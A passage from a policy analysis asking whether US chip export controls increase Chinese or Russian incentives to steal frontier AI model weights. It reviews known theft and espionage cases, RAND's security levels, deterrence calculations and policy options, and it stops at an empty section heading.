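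Both results can be true because the 2007 rule restricted particular products, while the Entity List cuts off whole companies. A company that loses one component can afford to develop a replacement. Albertson and colleagues found that listed companies lost 58 percent of their revenue and a third of their staff, though most seem to have stayed in business. Hayakawa and Yang found that the government gave more money to the companies under the strictest terms. Neither study looked for theft, but a company in that position has less to spend on research and a stronger tie to the state, and both might make stolen technology more attractive.

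Restricted companies also find other suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues report that Chinese companies under controls formed new relationships with domestic suppliers and bought more from foreign ones outside the United States. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) reports that American controls increased exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore. Other suppliers are less useful for AI models, because no company outside the United States has models as strong as the best American ones, and China would have to build its own.

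*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often programmers made their own working copies, or forks, of open software projects for language models. Around major American policy announcements, the weekly number of forks per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones, a difference of about one fork per project every eight weeks. The difference was greatest around announcements of chip restrictions. After the controls of October 2022, Chinese researchers also paid more attention to methods that save computing power.

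Jin and colleagues claim only an association. China was already promoting open-source software before the chip controls, and Chinese models were improving quickly for other reasons. But if the controls did help create China's open models, they also made a stolen American model less valuable to both China and Russia. A state with better compute-saving methods, however, could run a stolen model on fewer chips.

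### Applying the results to AI models

None of these studies counts thefts of model weights. Yoo and Lee's main data end in 2020, two years before the first broad controls on AI chips. The incident data for their alternative test run to 2024, but Yoo and Lee don't report separate results for the years after the chip controls. Adding more years of data wouldn't solve the problem, because their sanctions variable doesn't distinguish between light and severe restrictions. It has been 1 for China since 2017, so it didn't change when the United States cut off advanced chips in 2022.

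The studies also measure a different kind of substitution. In Yoo and Lee's theory, a state that is denied a technology steals that same technology. But the United States mainly restricts chips, and stealing model weights makes up for a chip shortage only indirectly. American companies also refuse to share their best weights, but no sanctions database records that refusal.

One also cannot simply multiply the chance of a theft by 2.5. If that chance were 2 percent a year without chip controls, the multiplier would raise it to 5 percent. But if rivalry alone had already made an attempt 90 percent likely, controls could add at most 10 percentage points. Controls might still lead an intelligence service to assign more people to the theft, and so make success more likely. For China, whose relations with the United States are among the most hostile in the data, the second situation is more plausible.

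Akoto's findings about similar economies are easier to apply. They suggest that China, whose developers compete directly with American ones, has a stronger economic motive to steal American models than Russia does, even though Russia faces much harsher export controls.

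## Known attempts to steal from AI and chip companies

By December 5, 2026, no government, court or AI developer had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. Companies and prosecutors have made public a handful of attempts to steal from AI developers, chip companies and AI researchers, along with thefts by criminals and by employees acting for themselves. These cases are too few for statistics, but they include details that Yoo and Lee's incident counts leave out: who was responsible, what they wanted, and whether export controls played a part.

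| Case | Was a state behind it? | Were weights the target? | Link to export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing of OpenAI staff, May 2024 | Suspected, not established | Unknown | Inferred from timing |
| Phishing around Taiwan's chip industry, March to June 2025 | Yes, in a security company's judgment | No | "Likely", in the same company's judgment |
| Linwei Ding's theft from Google, 2022 to 2023 | Not shown | No, data-center technology | None shown; the copying began before the chip controls |
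| Peter Williams's theft from a defense contractor, 2022 to 2025 | A Russian broker with government customers was involved | No, tools for exploiting software flaws | None shown |
| Spying on North American AI research, reported in September 2026 | Yes, in Google's judgment | Not specified | None shown |
| Extortion thefts and the Fireworks AI breaches, 2026 | No, criminals | Models in some extortion cases | None |

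None of the links in the last column comes from a document or statement from the attackers' side. At best, a security company has inferred the link.

### The phishing of OpenAI staff

In May 2024, someone posing as a ChatGPT user emailed American AI experts to ask for technical help, with an attachment that would have given the sender control of their computers. Proofpoint, an email security company that noticed the campaign, reported in its *Security Brief* that there were fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected with one leading American AI organization. The organization was OpenAI, which reported in *SweetSpecter* (2024) that the sender had written to employees' work and personal accounts, but that its security systems kept the emails out of work inboxes. OpenAI describes the attempts as failures.

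Proofpoint had some reason to suspect Chinese hackers, because the group used a modified version of a program popular with Chinese-speaking hackers and its earlier campaigns contained traces of Chinese. But Proofpoint had no further evidence for that attribution and could not confidently tie the campaign to any state's aims. OpenAI called the group "suspected China-based", relying partly on an unnamed source it considered credible. The group's other targets included a South Asian government organization, an American telecommunications company, and political bodies in the Middle East and Africa. Those look more like a spy agency's targets than a criminal's, so a state was plausibly involved, though nobody has established that.

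The group was also using ChatGPT, so it didn't need to break in to use OpenAI's model. OpenAI found accounts on the same infrastructure, and their users had asked about software flaws and topics that would interest government employees. Proofpoint thinks the group was probably after unpublished information about generative AI, because it targeted AI experts and wanted to reach "technical personnel". That information could be anything from research notes to model weights.

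Proofpoint linked the campaign to American policy only by its timing. On May 8, 2024, a news report revealed that the US government was working on new limits on Chinese access to generative AI. Proofpoint suggested that hackers might target people with inside knowledge if Chinese organizations lost access to the technology. But Proofpoint first saw the attackers' files that same day, when the group had already chosen its targets and written its bait, so the group was very unlikely to be reacting to that day's news. It could have been reacting to the chip controls of 2022 and 2023, but the date of the attack is not evidence of that.

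Coincidences like this are common because American policy changes so often. If news of another restriction on Chinese AI came out every 30 days, 15 of those days would fall within a week before or after such news, counting the day itself. An attack unrelated to export policy would then seem connected to it half the time.

### Spying on Taiwan's chip industry

Export controls give Chinese hackers a more obvious reason to spy on Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* describes campaigns by three Chinese state-sponsored groups between March and June 2025. Press reports at the time said the groups targeted 15 to 20 organizations. The targets included companies that design, make and test chips, and their suppliers.

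One group posed as a graduate student looking for work and wrote to recruiters at chip companies. Another posed as an investment firm and wrote to analysts at large investment banks who follow Taiwan's chip industry. These analysts may know which companies are expanding and who their customers are, even though they don't have chip designs. A government worried about its chip supply would also want that information.

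No theft from these campaigns is publicly known, but some of the attempts probably got further than an email. Proofpoint observed that the group that targeted analysts explored its targets' systems and then installed a remote-control tool where it found something of interest. Proofpoint bases its attribution partly on tools and servers that the attackers shared with known Chinese state groups. Because such groups often share tools, this is stronger evidence of a link to the Chinese state than of which unit was responsible.

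Proofpoint says the activity probably reflects China's push for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, particularly in light of American and Taiwanese export controls. The inference is stronger here than for OpenAI, because the targets make the products that the controls deny China. Proofpoint had earlier seen only sporadic attacks on the chip industry. Chinese groups targeted governments, aerospace companies and defense companies steadily throughout, so the rise in attacks on chip companies was not just part of a general increase in spying.

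Even so, the rise is hard to attribute to the controls. Proofpoint had recorded attempts on Taiwanese chip companies in October and November 2024, and it says Chinese groups have pursued the industry for many years. China's five-year plans had also been putting more emphasis on semiconductors, although the controls are one reason for that. Proofpoint is an email security company, so some of the rise may reflect what it can detect. It notes that many established Chinese groups had moved from email to other ways of getting in, while new groups that relied on phishing had appeared. The new groups would raise its count even if total spying had stayed the same.

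If the controls motivated this spying, they led spies to target chips rather than models. That would make sense for a government planning more than a year ahead, because knowing how to make better chips would help with every later model.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data centers

In the best-documented theft from a frontier developer, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer hired in 2019, spent about a year copying confidential documents to a personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports more than 2,000 pages, perhaps because it counts only those that contained trade secrets.

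The documents described how Google builds and runs its AI data centers. They covered the design of its Tensor Processing Units (Google's own AI chips), the network card that connects its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together on one model. The Justice Department doesn't list any model weights among the stolen secrets.

This kind of know-how could be valuable to a country under chip controls, though some of it more than the rest. To use the chip designs, a Chinese company would need a factory able to make the chips, a problem the Soviet Union also had with its copies of Intel processors. The software for coordinating thousands of chips would be easier to use. It would especially help developers who have to make up for weaker chips by using more of them, even if they had to rewrite parts of it for Huawei's hardware.

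Ding's own motives look commercial. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and by early 2023 he was founding his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern scanned Ding's badge at Google so that he would seem to be at work while he was in China promoting the company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

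Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025, they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. A jury convicted him on all fourteen in January 2026, and an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On August 20, 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

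To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, so the timing of his intent or knowledge mattered. Before the trial, Chhabria rejected Ding's argument that a government must also have sponsored or coordinated the theft, ruling that the law doesn't require this, Courthouse News Service reports.

Prosecutors charged Ding with thefts between May 2022 and April 2023, but their best evidence of his intentions came from later. In the fall of 2023, he applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also had evidence that he meant to work with two state-controlled organizations on an AI supercomputer and custom chips. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended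 in April 2023 from what he did that September or October.

Prosecutors tried to address that gap by pointing to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files and, according to their evidence, already hoped to work with the state. Chhabria replied that prosecutors had never told the jury the download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer said they could have fixed the problem at trial with a few sentences.

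The acquittal therefore depended on dates and on how prosecutors framed the charges. Chhabria did not rule out that Ding planned to work with the Chinese government. Even if the espionage convictions had stood, they would have shown only whom Ding meant to benefit, not that any official had requested or received the files. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* similarly distinguishes a commercial recipient in China from the Chinese government.

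On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He also ordered Ding to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is also appealing, so a higher court could restore the espionage counts.

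On October 19, before the appeals were decided, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the Chinese venture firm MiraclePlus, and on three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a share of the company. MiraclePlus denies having invested, The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports. China's commerce ministry said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Neither the State Department's stated reasons nor its choice of targets adds evidence that the Chinese government was involved.

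Ding started copying files on May 21, 2022, more than four months before BIS issued its first broad rule on AI chips, so chip controls can't explain why he began. The controls may still have increased demand for what he had taken. In November 2023, a month after BIS tightened the rule, Zhisuan promised in a document to copy Google's platform and then develop one "suited to China's national conditions". The wording might refer to the shortage of foreign chips, but it is also a stock phrase in Chinese politics.

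### Peter Williams and a Russian broker

Russia is more clearly connected to a theft from an American defense contractor. Peter Williams, an Australian who worked there, stole eight tools for exploiting software flaws that had no fix. He stole them between 2022 and 2025, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). The tools went to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as one of its customers. In February 2026 the State Department sanctioned the broker under the 2023 law it later used against Zhisuan.

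The contractor was not an AI company, but AI developers now hold similar secrets in their lists of unfixed software flaws. When a thief sells through a broker, a government can benefit from a theft it never ordered, which makes it hard to tell whether a state was behind the theft.

The timing of the thefts is weak evidence that export controls motivated them. They began in 2022, when the United States cut Russia off from most of its technology, but an American defense contractor would not have sold such tools to a Russian buyer before then either.

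### What Google reported in 2026

Google is well placed to notice attacks on AI companies because it investigates intrusions for other organizations and builds frontier models itself. In February 2026, its threat intelligence group said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threats (skilled, patient hackers who usually work for states). Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) describes only frequent attempts by private companies to extract models' capabilities, a practice called distillation.

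By September the group was more worried. Its September 8 report described hackers with various motives "increasingly targeting AI assets", according to CNN, and listed model weights among the high-value targets. The most relevant case involves a Chinese state group that Google calls UNC6508. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, UNC6508 specifically targets proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military research institutions in North America.

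If Google's attribution is right, this is the best public example of a state seeking AI know-how, and the closest of these cases to the theft of algorithmic insights. But the named targets are research institutions, not frontier developers, and a military research institute would interest Chinese spies even if the United States sold China every chip it wanted. The description of weights as a high-value target is a judgment about what hackers want, not a report that a state has taken any.

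The change between February and September could be smaller than it looks. In February, Google might not have counted a campaign against university and military researchers as a direct attack on frontier models, even if it had already begun. Google's February statement also covered only the preceding few months, so it doesn't conflict with the 2024 attempt against OpenAI's staff. Infosecurity Magazine says the recent targeting went beyond AI laboratories and frontier companies, which implies that some of those were also targeted, but it gives no details.

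### Thieves who want money

Google's September report describes extortion gangs that stole AI models, prompts, source code and research from organizations in North America and Europe and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid. The victims included technology, health care, pharmaceutical and media organizations. A company that uses AI to generate media lost source code and the scripts for its models, according to SecurityBrief. None of the victims is known to be a frontier developer.

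Fireworks AI, a California company that provides AI systems to more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators attributed the breach discovered on October 6 to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. The group took account details, billing information and credentials. On October 23, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, they used access from that attack to reach Fireworks' development machines and run a job of their own. They also accessed internal data, including datasets and other AI material.

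Fireworks didn't list model weights among the losses. At least some of the models on its servers would not have been worth stealing, because their weights were already public. Notion, a software company whose customers may have had data exposed in the breaches, had been using Fireworks to run these open-weight models.

Computing time and access to models are easier for a criminal to sell than frontier weights would be. In a report on similar attacks, Google described gangs that hijack companies' paid access to AI models and resell it. Victims have faced fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and some ran up $1 million before they cut off the access, according to Greig. Few buyers have the chips to run frontier weights or would accept the risk. An intelligence service could run them and accept the risk, so a gang that came across weights by accident might end up supplying a state,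 much as the Russian broker supplies stolen tools.

The Fireworks case also shows that timing can mislead. Someone broke into an American AI company and took datasets a few weeks before BIS restricted Chinese access to rented chips abroad. If investigators hadn't identified criminals as the culprits, analysts could easily have cited the breach as evidence that export controls drive Chinese theft.

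### What American intelligence has said

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) is the American intelligence agencies' official review of threats to the country. Published in March, it calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). These judgments about rivalry support the view that China has strong reasons to want American AI, but they aren't evidence that it has stolen any.

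In June 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers affiliated with China had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the past year. On December 4 the New York Times, citing American officials, reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US government agencies using an AI hacking tool. The breaches included sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to Reuters' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). If the accusation is right, lack of skill probably isn't why no thefts of AI model weights are known.

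### How much the lack of a confirmed case proves

A theft of weights becomes public knowledge only if someone notices it, establishes who did it and publishes the finding. Suppose each of these steps has an even chance once the one before it has happened. The public would then learn of one theft in eight. To see what follows from hearing of none, let π be the chance that a state has stolen frontier weights, as estimated before considering the silence, and let d be the chance that the public would know by now if it had. After allowing for the silence, the chance becomes

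π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

If the initial estimate of the chance that a theft has occurred is 30 percent, and the public would have heard of one theft in eight, the lack of any public report lowers that chance only to 27 percent. If the public would have heard of four in five, the chance falls to 8 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows what share of thefts would become public. But the lack of reports gives someone who expected a theft to stay secret little reason to change their mind.

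The known cases suggest that d is low, at least for recent thefts. Ding copied files for almost a year, and prosecutors charged him ten months after his last upload. Williams stole from his employer for about three years. OpenAI learned of the 2024 phishing campaign from a tip and identified itself as the target five months later. These delays come only from cases that came to light. If a frontier model were stolen today, free models could catch up with it before anyone announced the theft.

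Criminals and employees are also more likely than spies to end up in the public record. An extortion gang tells its victim about the theft to get paid, while an intelligence service tries to keep the theft secret. Prosecutors can try an engineer who lives in California but can rarely reach an intelligence officer in Beijing. As a result, Ding's case has the best evidence of what the thief took but little evidence of state involvement. The evidence of state involvement is stronger in the Taiwanese campaigns, but nobody has said publicly what the hackers took, if anything.

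The American government might know of a theft and keep quiet, as it did at first about Vetrov's documents in the 1980s. If it found a Chinese agency running a stolen model, it might prefer to keep watching. But American officials have been eager to accuse China, and in September 2026 three agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of distillation. Proof that China had stolen model weights would have made a much stronger accusation, so the officials' silence about such a theft is at least weak evidence that they lacked proof they could release.

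The link between export controls and a theft is even harder to document than the theft itself. Investigators can sometimes identify a group from its tools and servers, but they can rarely tell from those why it was given a particular target. Vetrov gave the West the KGB's list of what it wanted, but no comparable list of what Chinese or Russian agencies want from AI companies has become public.

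## What deters theft and how policy changes the incentive

A government that wants an American model may still decide not to steal it, because the operation could fail, cost too much or provoke a painful response. Under the decision rule from earlier, theft is worthwhile when p × G > c + q × P. Suppose a Chinese cyber unit values a stolen model at 100 (G) and has a 30 percent chance of getting it (p). The operation costs 2 (c), the chance of attribution is 10 percent (q), and the penalty would be 80 (P). Theft is then worthwhile, because the expected gain is 30, while the operation's cost plus the expected penalty is 2 + 8 = 10. The numbers are invented, but readers can use them to calculate how far any one term would have to change on its own before theft stopped being worthwhile.

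| Term | Starting value | Value at which theft stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 30% | 10% |
| Gain (G) | 100 | 33 |
| Cost of the operation (c) | 2 | 22 |
| Chance of attribution (q) | 10% | 35% |
| Penalty (P) | 80 | 280 |

### RAND's five security levels

A theft's chance of success depends largely on the developer's security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) rates that security by the most capable attacker it could withstand.

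| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, attacks sent out at random |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Individual hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Operations that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 times a year |
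| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations those states care about most |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. A developer needs two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5 it would also keep all weights that aren't serving customers on a completely isolated network. RAND wrote in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim an SL5 system would stop most top-priority attacks.

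The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Moving from SL3 to SL4 would lower the thief's chance of success and also increase what the thief must give up to make the attempt. A leading agency could try to steal from a developer at SL3 with one of the hundred or more standard operations it runs in a year. Against a developer at SL4, it would probably need one of its few top-priority operations, which it could otherwise use to go after military plans or other governments' secrets.

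### The December 2026 assessments

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at SL3 (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). In August, Anthropic had acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state hackers, and said no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

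Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed the rating in its reply. According to Protothema, OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that countering advanced state hackers would take more investment and cooperation between government and industry.

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to ynet. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced the delay, from November to January, in an essay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It was also moving more than 100 employees to safety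 and security work. Besides preventing theft, Anthropic wanted time to work on aligning its models with human values.

If the rating is right, a capable state that made the theft a priority would have a real chance of success, because SL3 isn't meant to stop such an attacker. The rating doesn't measure how large that chance is. RAND's levels are rough benchmarks, and a developer that falls short of SL4 could still defeat many state operations. It's unclear from the press accounts who made the assessments or whether they covered Anthropic's new clusters. A company could protect its most valuable model much better than the rest of its network.

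A state can also try more than once. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, five attempts would give a 41 percent chance of at least one success. In practice, a failed attempt might alert the developer and make the next one harder.

### The cost of an operation and the chance of getting caught

RAND points out that a state pays much less for each additional cyber operation because it already has the tools and staff. Analysts often estimate the cost of an attack from the price of the tools, such as $500,000 for a way to break into the Chrome browser, which can overstate what a state spends. American spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a former FBI director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. For a state operating on that scale, the money may matter less than the risk that the victim discovers a tool the state wanted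 to use elsewhere.

The developer may never discover the theft. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The United States doesn't need to accuse a thief publicly before it retaliates, and it may learn of a theft from a source inside the other government, as France did from the KGB officer Vladimir Vetrov. A Chinese agency can't know how much American intelligence can see of the agency's networks, so it may fear attribution more than the public record would justify.

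### What the penalties have amounted to

Criminal charges are a weak threat to people in China. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* concedes that charges would be difficult to enforce. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, and none has stood trial. Charges are more of a threat to an insider in California, though former Google engineer Linwei Ding received a sentence of less than a year.

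BIS can put a company on the Entity List much more easily than prosecutors can win a conviction, because it needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company threatens American interests. It listed Zhipu in January 2025, but if the American agencies' accusation is right, the listing didn't stop the company from distilling American models. Just Security reports that listed Chinese technology companies have also set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. A BIS rule automatically extended restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, but the United States suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

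Financial sanctions could damage a company with foreign customers and investors, but they would hardly affect China's Ministry of State Security, which has neither. They are therefore more likely to deter theft on behalf of Chinese industry than theft on behalf of an intelligence service.

A severe penalty could also hurt the United States. China has already restricted exports of critical minerals, and according to Just Security, the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths and little buffer against a long cutoff. Chinese officials may therefore doubt that Washington would carry out its threats. In September 2026, the same month that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, the White House hosted a Chinese state visit and took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The accusation evidently didn't end cooperation, though proof that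 China had stolen model weights might have.

Threatening to steal Chinese models in return is also a weak deterrent, because the leading Chinese developers publish many of their best models. The United States could try to find and disable the data center running a stolen copy, but an attack on Chinese territory might lead to a much larger conflict.

### The 2015 understanding

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial gain. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 and created a sanctions program for cyber theft in April 2015. The threat of sanctions probably helped persuade China to agree.

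Recorded Chinese spying fell afterward, but actual spying may not have, and in December 2018 American and British officials accused China of breaking its commitment. Lohn remembers the early optimism but hears less of it now, because the Chinese government seems to treat hacking as one of several ways to acquire American technology. At best, the understanding reduced commercial theft for a few years. Even a temporary reduction would be useful for AI, since a stolen model loses most of its lead within months.

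The understanding applied to theft for commercial gain, so it would not have covered the most likely reason to steal a model. Lohn is unsure whether it covered even the theft of American government personnel records. An agency that stole a model to find software flaws could say it was conducting ordinary intelligence work. American officials would struggle to object on principle, because their own agencies spy on foreign governments.

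### Tighter chip controls

Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, has testified that a lack of advanced chips is the "central bottleneck" keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at about 16 times China's, a larger gap than the customs records cited earlier suggest. It puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones. Supporters of tighter controls want to preserve that lead. The Chip Security Act, a proposal in Congress, would make smuggling harder by requiring companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorized places.

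Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smugglers will keep evading export controls and that better methods let Chinese developers do more with fewer chips. It adds that Washington changes its policy so often that allies can't plan around it. But if Chatham House is right that the controls barely slow China, they also add little to its motive for theft.

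Export controls that work raise the value of a stolen model for small uses, but not necessarily for large ones. If they lengthened the American lead from four months to six, the gain in the invented example would rise from 100 to 150. Deterring theft would then require keeping its chance of success below 7 percent instead of 10. A government that tightens chip controls therefore needs its AI companies to improve their security.

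### Freer chip sales

Selling China more chips would shorten a stolen model's lead over China's own models, but it would also give China more chips to run the stolen model on. The growth rates used earlier suggest that doubling a country's computing power would eventually cut its lag by about three months. Suppose a country is eight months behind and has 100,000 chips to spare for a stolen model. Suppose also that sales double both its computing power and its spare chips, then double them again.

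| | Before sales | After one doubling | After two doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the stolen model | 8 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| Chips to spare | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Value for a team using 20,000 chips, in chip-months | 160,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Value for a use that fills every spare chip, in chip-months | 800,000 | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |

As the number of chips grows, the theft loses value for the small team from the start, but for the large use it gains value at first and then loses it. One percent more chips adds 1 percent to the number at work and shortens the lead by 1 percent of 12 / ln 15 months, or 0.044 months. That loss is less than 1 percent of the lead if the lead is longer than about 4.4 months, so the value of the theft rises until the lead shrinks to that length and falls after that.

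The general American lead is three to four months, so on these assumptions more chip sales would reduce the value of theft even for uses that need many chips. The lead in cybersecurity is longer, but that work needs few chips, so the value of stealing a model for it would also fall. A thief who could take an unreleased model would gain a longer lead, and more chips could then make the theft more valuable for uses that need many of them.

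These effects would occur at different times. China could run a stolen model on new chips as soon as they were installed, but its companies would need months of training to narrow the gap. In the meantime, doubling the spare chips would double the value of stealing a model for large-scale use but would not change its value for small-scale use. This would matter mainly if China meant to use the model across its economy, which would be hard to keep secret.

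Eventually, freer sales would probably weaken the motive to steal, but not necessarily enough to prevent a theft. If one doubling cut the cyber unit's gain from 100 to 62.5, its expected gain would be almost 19, still well above the expected cost of 10.

Chip sales would also raise the penalty for theft if the United States could respond by cutting off the supply. In this example, theft would no longer be worthwhile once the penalty had slightly more than doubled, to about 168. But the Chinese government has limited imports of American chips, partly to avoid depending on them. As long as it does, the United States can't do much to narrow the gap by selling chips or to deter theft by threatening to stop.

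The most serious objection to freer chip sales is that they reduce theft by helping China build the models it would otherwise have stolen. An attempted theft might have a 30 percent chance of success, while a company that buys enough chips has a good chance of training a comparable model a few months later and can then use the same chips to train the next one. If the United States mainly wants to keep China from obtaining such models, reducing theft is a poor reason to sell it chips.

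### Stronger laboratory security

Better security makes theft less likely to succeed, whatever the thief's motive. Developers can make some improvements fairly quickly. In 2025, OpenAI limited employees to the projects they had clearance for, kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, and introduced biometric checks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

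Reaching SL5 would take years. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls and aims for that level by 2028 or 2029, starting with the buildings, hardware and staffing that companies must plan well in advance. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running finished models at SL5, with limited connections and fixed software. This design would suit an intelligence agency better than a company with millions of users. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 sooner.

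Security measures also slow research. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought a developer had to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought that unnecessary or impossible. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If every American developer waited that long while Chinese companies kept their pace, a stolen model would be worth less, but a four-month American lead, which the security was supposed to protect, would shrink by about a third.

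A state that wants a frontier model can target whichever leading developer is easiest to break into, so a single company that improves its security may only divert the thief to a competitor. This is a strong argument for compulsory standards. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to.

Lohn suggests limiting federal requirements to developers that can afford them, as a California law does by covering only companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Congress could also demand proof of adequate security before it helps AI companies with energy or exempts them from regulation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers protect their whole development environment and give a government agency details on request.

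Thieves might respond by targeting algorithmic insights instead of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a developer usually can't secure these insights as a single file, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. China could gain a great deal from this change of target. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into restricted systems, partly to protect such secrets.

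### Penalties for theft and distillation

The main bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, mostly addresses distillation, despite its name. It would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organizations that improperly copy American models by querying them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The government would then consider adding them to the Entity List or sanctioning them under a 1977 emergency powers law.

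The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill on April 22, 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026). It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). Hansen argues that stopping distillation would give American developers more time to make their models safe. According to Just Security, developers' own defenses can't impose the consequences that would change Chinese companies' behavior.

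Critics consider the bill's definition of distillation too broad. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that the definition relies heavily on violations of companies' terms of service, which vary by company and change often. Critics would rather the bill penalize deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each organization it names, so that it doesn't simply repeat AI companies' accusations. Lohn worries instead that the bill may be too weak to deter anyone.

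Harsh penalties for distillation could make stealing weights more attractive. If the penalties worked, Chinese models would fall further behind, and a stolen model would be worth more. The penalties would also narrow the difference in risk between distillation and theft. The House Select Committee wants the Commerce Department to "treat model extraction as industrial espionage". But if a company faces the same sanctions for querying a model as for receiving stolen weights, the sanctions give it no reason to choose distillation over theft. Reserving the heaviest penalties for stolen weights, and for companies that knowingly use them, would preserve that incentive.

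### A US–China agreement

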